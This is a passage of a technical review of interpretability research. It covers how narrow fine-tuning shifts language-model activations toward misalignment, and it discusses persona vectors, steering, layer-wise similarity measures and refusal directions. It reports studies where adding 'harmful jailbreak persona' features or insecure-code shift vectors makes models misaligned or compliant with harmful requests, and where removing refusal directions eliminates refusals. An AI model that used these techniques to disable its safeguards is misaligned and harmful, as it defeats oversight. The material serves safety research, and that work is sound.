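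Most of the 200 features with the largest increases in each comparison had no obvious connection with misalignment. Vetter and colleagues selected about 30 per model by reading their descriptions, and one in five of these made the model misaligned when added. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. In Gemma 2, three features had strong effects with different content, including grandiose declarations of power and rigid views about gender.

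They also used a strict control, drawing 50 random features from the same lists of features that had increased. The highest coherent misalignment rates for these averaged 0.06% to 0.20% in three models, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features selected by description. Most of the selected features also had little effect, but the few strong effects did not come from steering in general.

The size of a feature's increase did not predict how well it steered, so ranking directions by their share of the shift would have been a poor way to find the harmful ones, as in the first section's example of the admitted mistake. A feature's ability to cause misalignment also did not predict its ability to reduce it. Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature reduced misalignment to about 1% in models trained on each of the three subjects, but subtracting the feature that caused misalignment most strongly did not.

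Fine-tuning also weakened features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant, and strengthening such features could reduce misalignment about as well. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a similar effect. At least part of the misalignment may therefore come from the model losing its assistant character rather than gaining a harmful one.

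Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for texts that activated the harmful features. They found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these texts did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. A text that strongly activates a direction when the model reads it may not teach the model to act along that direction.

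### Persona vectors and steering during training

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a simpler way to find trait directions, which they called persona vectors. Their automated method starts from a description of a trait such as evil, sycophancy or hallucination. It prompts the model both to show the trait and to suppress it, then takes the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

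To relate fine-tuning to the trait, one projects the average shift between the original and the fine-tuned model on the persona direction u:

shift along the trait = mean(h_fine-tuned − h_original) · u

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that these vectors predict and control the changes in personality that narrow fine-tuning produces. The projection onto u can predict behaviour even when most of the shift lies in other directions. With u = (0.71, 0, 0.71), the shifts (2, 0, 2) and (2, 6, 2) both have a projection of 2.83, but the first lies entirely along u, while only 18% of the second's squared length does. If later layers respond only to the projection, the two shifts will have the same effect on the trait, and the correlation between projection and behaviour will be just as high as it would be if both shifts lay entirely along u.

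*Where is the Mind?* points out that fine-tuning would be equivalent to steering if it added a constant vector along a persona direction. This is a strong condition, because fine-tuning can add different vectors for different texts and at different layers. GPT-4o's lasting tendency to write insecure code also suggests that it learns something besides the persona.

The projection also tracks some traits better than others. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), a language model wrote system prompts that called for five levels of each trait. The persona scores rose roughly in line with the requested level for most traits, but the relation was weak for hallucination.

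Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used persona vectors to prevent the change, by adding the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Suppose that imitating the training answers requires a shift of (2, 1, 2), and that (2, 0, 2) is the trait. If they add (2, 0, 2) throughout training, the weights only need to learn (0, 1, 0). When they remove the added vector, the model keeps what it learned and lacks the trait. It is more common to leave training unchanged and subtract the vector whenever the model runs.

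Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested steering during training on data designed to teach sycophancy or hallucination. They added each vector at one layer and varied its strength from 0 to 3. Without steering, training raised the traits from between 4% and 34% to between 89% and 100%. They also measured how often the models carried out harmful requests from a standard test, HarmBench:

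| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy at strength 3 | 59.8% | 27.9% | 76.4% |
| Harmful requests carried out, strength 0 → 3 | 20% → 14% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 48% → 48% |
| Hallucination at strength 3 | 77.3% | 94.6% | 70.0% |
| Harmful requests carried out, strength 0 → 3 | 72.3% → 4.4% | 61.0% → 22.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge varied by at most 2.1 points as the strength increased. A developer who checked only knowledge and coherence would have missed the side effects on refusal. The three safety tests also gave conflicting results. With the sycophancy vector in Qwen 14B, the success rate on HarmBench stayed the same, a second score improved, and compliance with a third set of unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%.

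Tang and colleagues conclude that the hallucination vector acts more strongly on refusal than on hallucination. They also raise the possibility that it mostly prevents damage. Training on the hallucination data had made the models far more compliant with harmful requests than training on the sycophancy data, so steering had more to undo. Each result comes from a single run.

The traits mostly survived, which is a problem for the simple account in the example. If a model could learn the training answers only by shifting along u at that layer, a strong enough vector should have made the shift unnecessary. A strength of 3 may have been too low, or training may have produced the same behaviour through other directions and layers. Subtracting the vector while the original models ran reduced the traits to below 6%, but this doesn't show that subtraction is better, because those models had never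 learned the traits. Subtracting the hallucination vector also reduced Llama's coherence to 40%.

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) compares two remedies on a misaligned model that processes images and text. Further training on harmless answers reduced the model's misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8, and subtracting a vector reduced the score less.

### Broad harm from a vector alone

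Cao and colleagues tested whether the average shift from narrow training is enough to make a model harmful without that training. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, ran each original and its fine-tuned copy on 6,000 coding requests without the answers, and averaged the shift between the two at each layer over the requests.

In Qwen 3.5 27B, which has 64 layers, they added three times these average shifts at layers 22 to 25 of the original model. They did so for every token of the prompt and the first few of the answer. The table gives the share of requests from StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, that received a coherent and harmful answer:

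| | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Vectors from models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice were enough to produce a comparable effect, but vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code were not. The steered models' answers also contained less stray code than those of the fine-tuned models.

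The vectors work less well as a description of what fine-tuning did. In Gemma and Llama, they made the model much more harmful on this test than the training they came from. In Qwen 3.5 27B, adding them at strength 1, which corresponds to the average shift that training caused, produced harmful answers to only 0.3% of requests. The rate peaked at 37.4% at strength 2.5 and fell to zero at strength 5, where almost all answers were incoherent. Even strength 1 probably overstates the shift, because Cao and colleagues added all four layers' vectors, and a later layer's shift already includes much of what earlier layers added. The fine-tuned model's behaviour must therefore depend on something these vectors omit, such as shifts at other layers, differences between texts or changes later in the answer.

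The tests also measure willingness to carry out harmful requests, which Betley and colleagues distinguish from emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues found no strong signal on StrongREJECT in models that gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. So the vectors may work largely by suppressing refusal, and a simple check would be to compare them with each model's refusal direction. The experiments by Soligo and by Vetter and colleagues are better evidence that a vector alone can cause broad misalignment, because their questions don't ask for anything harmful.

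### The subject of the training data

The average shift can look quite different on other texts. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of random web pages. For each of the five positions, they averaged the shift at the middle layer over 10,000 texts. They translated these averages into words by inserting them into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When they added the vector more strongly, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with advice on doubling one's returns. An AI agent with access to such results identified the general aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents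 that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as well.

On unrelated text, the model's average shift pointed towards finance rather than villainy, although Turner and colleagues had built the model to study misalignment. This is compatible with Soligo's result. Suppose training adds (3, 0, 0), which represents finance, to every activation, and also adds (0, 0, 1) whenever the model gives a harmful answer. The average shift on web text is then (3, 0, 0), while Soligo's contrast between harmful and harmless answers cancels the finance component and gives (0, 0, 1). The total shift for a harmful answer is (3, 0, 1), so finance accounts for 90% of its squared length, even though the harm depends on the other 10%.

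Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant part is a form of overfitting, because every training example shares a subject. Removing it made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly prevented it, but sometimes also made the models learn the intended material less well. They warn that narrowly trained models may not represent models given ordinary post-training well. The warning applies to directions too, since someone who wanted a single vector to work well would choose a similarly uniform set of examples.

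A third way to describe the change is to learn which features differ between the two models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that processes activations from both models together. It describes a pair of activations, a from the original and b from the fine-tuned model, with one list of feature strengths z but two sets of directions:

a ≈ W_original z and b ≈ W_fine-tuned z

An ordinary crosscoder can miss the effects of narrow training because they are so small. If an activation has length 100 and the shift has length 2, the shift makes up only 0.04% of the squared length, so ignoring it costs the crosscoder almost nothing. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a separate penalty for getting the difference wrong:

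‖(b − a) − (W_fine-tuned − W_original) z‖²

This penalty counts only features that are not reserved for what the models share. In a model with emergent misalignment, the method found a "toxic persona" feature that could steer behaviour in both directions, and another feature for apologies and refusals. The texts that activated the toxic persona feature most strongly included manipulation and role play, but also cryptocurrency and risky investments. So although the method was designed to isolate the effects of training, it combined the subject of the training data and the broader misbehaviour in one feature.

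### One layer or many

Most of these descriptions cover only a small part of the network's depth:

| Work | What describes the change | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ten features | The middle layer |
| Vetter and colleagues | Individual features | Two or three per model, steered one at a time |
| Tang and colleagues | A persona vector | One per model and trait |
| Cao and colleagues | Average shifts | Usually a few neighbouring layers, with a vector for each |
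| Minder and colleagues | Average shifts on early tokens | The middle layer |
| Kassem and colleagues | Features of both models | One intermediate layer, usually the middle |
| Shone and Dunlap | Individual neurons | Throughout the network |

Comparing neurons can reveal where training altered a model, whereas a shift at the middle layer may have started in any earlier layer. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its earlier version, in cases of backdoors (behaviours that a trigger sets off), emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons already had after pretraining, much as the persona account would predict. The comparison also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights. Neurons write in roughly the same basis across most layers, so one can look for a common effect among neurons at different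 depths, which a separate set of features for one layer doesn't allow.

For Turner's smallest change, however, a direction can be the simpler description. Suppose a rank-one correction ba applies to the matrix that holds the neurons' output vectors, with w_j as the vector for neuron j. Then

w_j → w_j + a_j b

Every neuron with a nonzero a_j now also writes a little of b. Comparing neurons would show thousands of small changes, all multiples of b.

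## Base and fine-tuned models compared at every layer

A shift at the middle layer does not show where training had its effect in the network, so researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on the same texts and compare their activations at every layer. The usual measures show how much each layer has changed, but other methods are needed to find the direction of the change, and the result depends on the concept.

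### Two measures of size

Let X be a table of activations from the original model at one layer, with one row per text, and let Y be the corresponding table from the fine-tuned model. If we simply subtracted one table from the other, a rotation of the whole space could look like a large change, even though it leaves the relations between the texts the same. Two common measures ignore rotations. Both start by centring each table, which means subtracting its average row from every row.

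Procrustes distance then scales each table to a total length of one and turns Y until it fits X as closely as possible:

distance = min over R of ‖X − YR‖

R is an orthogonal map, like the one Gangloff fitted between layers, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The distance is 0 if the tables match after turning and scaling, and is at most √2.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the other measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). It starts from the dot products between all pairs of texts, which XXᵀ contains for the original model and YYᵀ for the fine-tuned one. A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), explains CKA as the cosine of the angle between these two tables. This works out as

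CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

A CKA of 1 means the two sets of activations are identical except for a rotation and a uniform change of scale, as *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) notes.

Suppose that four texts have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and that training changes all four in the same way:

| What training does to each activation | Procrustes distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|
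| Adds (5, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Turns it by 90 degrees | 0 | 1 |
| Doubles the first number | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Doubles the second number | 0.32 | 0.86 |

The last two changes have different directions but the same scores on both measures. If later layers respond only to the first number, only one of these changes can affect behaviour, and neither measure shows which one.

The first row matters more for steering, because steering adds the same vector to every activation and centring removes it. A model that differed from the original only by a constant vector at one layer would therefore seem unchanged at that layer. Later layers might still show a difference, because the vector can affect them differently for each text.

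### Change grows towards the output

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, applied both measures to 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models included transformers, as well as a recurrent network and a state-space model, which both work without attention. For each run, Billa averaged the activations over the tokens in each of 290 texts and compared the base and fine-tuned models at seven depths, from 10% to 100%. A straight line fitted to the seven distances has a positive slope if change grows towards the output.

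The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard runs and close to zero in the other. The training settings made a positive slope almost certain in some of these runs. Billa froze the bottom half of the layers in 38 of them, so nothing could change at the first three depths, and used smaller learning rates for earlier layers in another 38. But the slope was also positive in 113 of the remaining 114 runs, so these settings don't explain the pattern.

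Models differed greatly in how much of the change was concentrated in the last layer. In GPT-2, the last layer accounted for 98% of the change that CKA detected over the seven depths. It accounted for 41% in BERT, an older model that fills gaps in a text, and 47% in Pythia, an open model built for research. In eight of nine models, the slope also tended to be steeper when the new training task was less like the original one. Billa measured this similarity before training by comparing the gradients that the two tasks produce at the last layer.

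### Equal steps at every layer

Later layers are closer to the output, where training measures the error, and they usually receive larger updates. The slope could reflect nothing more than that. Billa therefore retrained five of the models with a control that rescales the update of every layer ℓ after each step, so that

‖ΔW_ℓ‖ / ‖W_ℓ‖ = 0.001

Each layer's weights then change by the same proportion, but each update keeps its direction. If larger updates fully explained the slope, it should disappear.

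| Model and training task | Slope, standard | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, next-token prediction | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| OPT-125M, next-token prediction | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-160M, next-token prediction | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2, telling sentences apart | 0.85 | −0.01 |

The slope did vanish in Pythia, but it became steeper in GPT-2 and OPT. Billa connects this to a difference in design. In GPT-2 and OPT, the MLP's input includes the output of the attention step just before it, whereas in Pythia attention and the MLP take the same activation as input. Small models with the GPT-2 and OPT design kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 cases. Among small models with Pythia's design, only CodeGen kept a clear positive slope, on two of its four tasks. The distinction did not hold at larger scale, where Pythia-1.4B had a slope of 0.27 and OPT-1.3B had a slope of 0.10.

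The training task matters too. The last row of the table comes from contrastive training, which teaches a model to represent copies of the same sentence alike and different sentences differently. In models like GPT-2, this training sends almost no gradient to the early layers. The control scales that small gradient up to a full-sized step, which is then mostly noise. So the slope may disappear partly because the control adds random change near the input.

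Billa takes a slope that survives the control as a sign of structure in the representation itself. The slope could also come from accumulation, because a shift at an early layer stays in the residual stream and later layers add their own. If ten layers each contributed a shift of length 1, all at right angles to one another, the total would have length 1 after the first layer and about 3.2 after the tenth. Equal steps don't remove this effect. The depth profile therefore has at least three possible sources besides the model's design: the size of the updates, the training task and the accumulation of shifts.

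### From a base model to an assistant

Billa's runs don't include post-training methods such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. It covers Mistral 7B and the OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

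In OLMo 2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. Training therefore left most relations between texts almost unchanged, even though it visibly changed the model's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also measured the distance between the two models' average activations, which centring hides. It stayed below 1 in most layers and rose to over 12 in the last five. Some of that rise occurs because activations get much longer near the output.

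The layers that changed least were the best ones to train. When Zhao and colleagues applied LoRA only to the middle layers, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was 37.5%, compared with 28% when they applied it to all layers. Restricting it to the bottom or top fifth worked less well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that new information overwrites old features in the top layers but combines with them in the middle.

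### Size of change and causal importance

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared representational change with causal importance. They fine-tuned four models, ranging from 0.1 billion to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To measure change, they compared each head's attention weights and each layer's activations before and after training.

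To measure importance, they used a gradient method similar to the one Cheng and colleagues used to trace refusal vectors. They masked the information that a task depends on, such as the word "tedious" in a film review, and estimated how much the resulting change in each connection affected the answer. The 400 highest-scoring connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of a model's performance. Corrupting them reduced performance by 79% to 86%. Corrupting 400 random connections did less damage but still reduced performance by 44% to 67%.

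The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones where attention had changed most. The activations changed most in the last tenth of the network. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly related to its causal importance.

The comparison doesn't quite test whether the changes were important. A connection that worked well before fine-tuning and didn't change during it can still be essential to the task. To measure the importance of the change itself, one would copy the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer into the original model and measure how much of the improvement carries over. The result does rule out the common shortcut of looking for a skill in the layers that changed most.

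Small changes can also matter because there are many of them. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines how direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better of two answers more probable, makes a language model less toxic. According to the summary in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model keeps the vectors that promote toxic text and learns offsets, distributed across the network, that bypass them.

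Such offsets would add up from layer to layer, as in the ten-layer example. If they were the same for every text, CKA would stay at 1 at every depth and would not detect them.

### Truthfulness stays, refusal moves

Du and colleagues asked whether post-training changes the directions of particular concepts. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with its official assistant version and with a version that had received only SFT. They computed one difference-in-means vector from true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in, and another from harmful and harmless requests. They then tried the base model's directions in the assistant:

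| Test on the assistant version | With its own direction | With the base model's |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements about cities told apart | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| General facts told apart from false statements | 82.5% | 80.9% |
| Steering between "true" and "false" on cities (1 = complete) | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Harmful requests refused after removing the direction | 1% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused after adding the vector | 100% | 8% |

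The base model's truthfulness direction steered the assistant as well as the assistant's own did, and the two directions had a high cosine similarity. Without steering, the assistant refused 98% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the assistant, and its cosine similarity to the assistant's refusal direction was very low. The two models stored facts in nearly the same places. When Du and colleagues copied activations between runs on true and false statements, the two models' maps of influential layers and tokens had correlations of 0.98 or more.

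The truthfulness result is a useful control for the refusal result. If post-training had rotated the activations as a whole, it would have rotated both the truthfulness and refusal directions. Since the truthfulness direction stayed in place, the low similarity for refusal needs a more specific explanation.

The two refusal vectors may differ because they represent different things. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its vector may mostly represent harmful subject matter, while the assistant's vector also represents the decision to refuse. Du and colleagues also selected the most effective layer and token for each vector, so the two could come from different layers and differ partly because directions drift across layers.

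The contrast was also less sharp in the SFT version. Adding the base model's vector raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, so that vector could still induce refusals after SFT. Removing the SFT version's own direction only lowered refusals of harmful requests from 99% to 79%, so most refusals did not require it.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tracked the refusal direction at every layer after three kinds of training. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B with plain SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method. Each kind of training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions also differed from one another. Those from plain SFT and ORPO were the most similar. In Gemma, their cosine similarity fell slowly from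 0.80 to 0.72 through the late layers.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences to the training method rather than the data, but the data also differed. The two SFT methods used 20,000 prompts, while ORPO, which needs pairs of answers, used 11,179. The reasoning examples also contain text that the plain ones lack. The experiment does show that the refusal direction in models fine-tuned from the same base model depends on how they were trained to refuse.

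### Safety training as a map from old activations to new ones

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, described what safety training did to each activation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, already an assistant, to refuse a range of jailbreaks, which lowered its average harmfulness score from 0.65 to 0.05. At each layer they then fitted an affine map, a matrix W and a vector b, to predict the activation after training from the one before:

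h_after ≈ W h_before + b

The predicted shift is therefore (W − I)h + b, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. A singular value decomposition splits the first term into simple parts:

(W − I)h = σ₁(v₁·h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·h)u₂ + …

Each part measures the activation along one direction, v, and moves it along another, u, just as a rank-one LoRA correction does. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. The singular values σ give the strength of each part, from largest to smallest. For example, let

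- σ₁ = 3, v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₁ = (0, 0, 1)
- σ₂ = 1, v₂ = (0, 1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1, 0)

An activation of (2, 1, 0) then shifts by (0, 1, 6).

Pan and colleagues counted the parts that matter by finding the smallest number whose σ² add up to at least a chosen fraction of the total. In the example, the squares are 9 and 1, so one part covers 90% and covering 95% takes both. With SFT, one part was enough in the first ten layers of Llama, whichever fraction they chose. The number then rose to a peak around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. With DPO, it kept rising until the last layer.

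The strongest part was most clearly connected with refusal. Its v responded mainly to harmful subject matter, and in later layers the projection onto it predicted whether the model would refuse. Some of the weaker parts responded to features of jailbreaks, such as hypothetical stories and role play. Removing one of these weaker directions stopped the model from refusing one type of jailbreak but hardly affected its refusals of other types. Removing the strongest direction at layer 25 eliminated the refusals the model had learned from the training.

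Pan and colleagues also suppressed most of the weaker directions while leaving the strongest alone. The model refused less often, and the projection on the strongest direction changed too, so the weaker directions seem to influence refusal partly through the strongest one. This resembles the earlier examples in which several inputs contribute to one sum. A single direction can therefore control the decision to refuse even though the model learns several ways of reaching that decision during training.

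A count of one doesn't establish that one direction describes the change at a layer, for two reasons. First, the decomposition omits b, the part of the shift that is the same for every text and would be the easiest to imitate with a steering vector. Second, a part's share of the σ² is not its share of the shift, because activations extend further along some directions than others. In the example, an activation of (1, 10, 0) shifts by (0, 10, 3), and the second part accounts for 92% of the shift's squared length although it has only 10% of the σ².

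### Is there a subspace reserved for safety?

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety occupies its own subspace (all the combinations of a few directions), and that this subspace could be protected while the rest of the model learns. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the strongest directions of the difference as the candidate safety subspace.

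They then trained the aligned models further, on mathematics problems or on harmful answers. Both updates had about the same share of their squared length inside the candidate subspace, and random subspaces of the same size contained about as much. But keeping only the part of an update inside the candidate subspace preserved more of the gain in mathematics, and more of the harm, than keeping a random part of equal length. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect on behaviour.

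Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then deleted the part of the update inside the subspace. This didn't help, because mathematical ability fell along with harmfulness. When they compared the main directions of different updates, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than the harmful update did with the alignment update.

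These tests are good evidence against filtering weight updates to keep a model safe. The claim about activations has weaker support. Ponkshe and colleagues found the directions along which activations vary most, separately for harmful and useful prompts, and the two sets overlapped well above chance. But a direction can separate two groups perfectly and still account for little of the variation within either group. For example, harmful prompts might give activations of (10, 0, 1) and (−10, 0, 1), and useful ones (10, 0, −1) and (−10, 0, −1). Both groups then vary most along (1, 0, 0), but the sign of the third number still identifies every harmful prompt.

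Linear probes do separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in many models. The findings are compatible if safety depends on directions that carry little variance and aren't separate from the rest of the model's computation. Removing such a direction can stop refusals, but no large region of the activations or weights is used only for safety.

### Harmless training that weakens refusal

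Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal even when the training data are harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,600 ordinary instructions, and it then began to answer a request about robbing a bank. The same amount of training on mathematics problems left its refusal intact. The researchers wanted to know whether a model with weakened refusal no longer recognises harmful requests or recognises them and complies anyway.

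They trained linear probes for harmfulness on eight chat models, froze the probes, and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions. Freezing matters because a new probe could find the information in a new place, whereas a frozen one tests whether the old direction still works. They used the discriminability index d′, which compares the distance between two groups with the spread within them, and calculated

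retention = d′ in the fine-tuned model / d′ in the original

They read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text between the request and the model's answer.

| Median retention | Refusal weakened (84 models) | Refusal kept (54 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token of the template | 0.38 | 0.87 |

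At the end of the request, the old probe worked as well as before in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The activations there had moved without reducing the separation. At the end of the template, the activations for harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while those for harmless requests had stayed where they were. Models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more tended to have lower retention (rank correlation −0.87). The groups began to separate between 30% and 69% of depth, depending on the model, so the change was not confined to the last layers.

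Every kind of fine-tuning changes how answers begin, so some loss of probe accuracy at the template's last token is normal. Retention there for a frozen probe of request length fell to 0.72 in models that kept refusing and 0.58 in those that didn't. This gives Cao and colleagues a baseline for the change that any training causes, and the harmfulness probe follows refusal much more closely than the baseline does.

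Both tokens come from the same texts, models and layers, but only one shows the problem. Averaging over all the tokens of a text, as the depth profiles do, could easily hide it. The result also adds to Du's comparison by showing that the model can keep its representation of harmful content while the link from that representation to refusal weakens.

### Keeping the refusal direction doesn't keep a model safe

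In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (October 2026), Ruellan and Benavides-Prado followed the refusal direction through three rounds of training, on programming, German summaries and science questions. They used the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and computed a new difference-in-means vector after each round.

The researchers compared ordinary training with two remedies that each mix in 500 safety examples. The first trains the model to give the supplied answers, which are refusals for harmful prompts and helpful replies for harmless ones. The second, distillation, trains it to match the original model's logits on those examples. The table shows results after the third round, averaged over three task orders. "Refusals removed" is the share of refusals eliminated by removing the model's current refusal direction.

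| | Cosine with original direction | Harmful requests carried out | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.00 | 52.1% | 42% |
| Mistral, ordinary training | 0.74 | 69.6% | none |
| Mistral, supplied answers | 0.72 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Mistral, distillation | 0.98 | 46.7% | 32% |
| Llama, original | 1.00 | 5.8% | 69% |
| Llama, ordinary training | 0.89 | 38.3% | 65% |
| Llama, supplied answers | 0.83 | 1.2% | 6% |
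| Llama, distillation | 0.99 | 4.9% | 71% |

Ordinary training and training on supplied answers turned Mistral's refusal direction by similar angles, about 43 and 44 degrees. Ordinary training made the model much more harmful, while training on supplied answers made it carry out almost no harmful requests. Distillation barely changed the direction and kept most of the original model's faults. The angle therefore shows how far a model has moved from its starting point, but a developer still has to test whether the original model behaved well.

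The supplied answers had two drawbacks. They raised Mistral's refusal rate on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous from 13.0% to 66.4%. On Llama, they produced refusals that no longer depended much on the extracted direction. In the removal test, Llama refused all 60 harmful prompts before the direction was removed, and removing it eliminated only 6% of those refusals.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept the layer and token fixed when they computed each new direction. After training, Llama's refusals may depend on a direction at another layer or token, or on several directions at once. Repeating the search for the most effective layer and token after each round would show whether training had moved the refusal direction to a different layer or whether a single direction was no longer enough.
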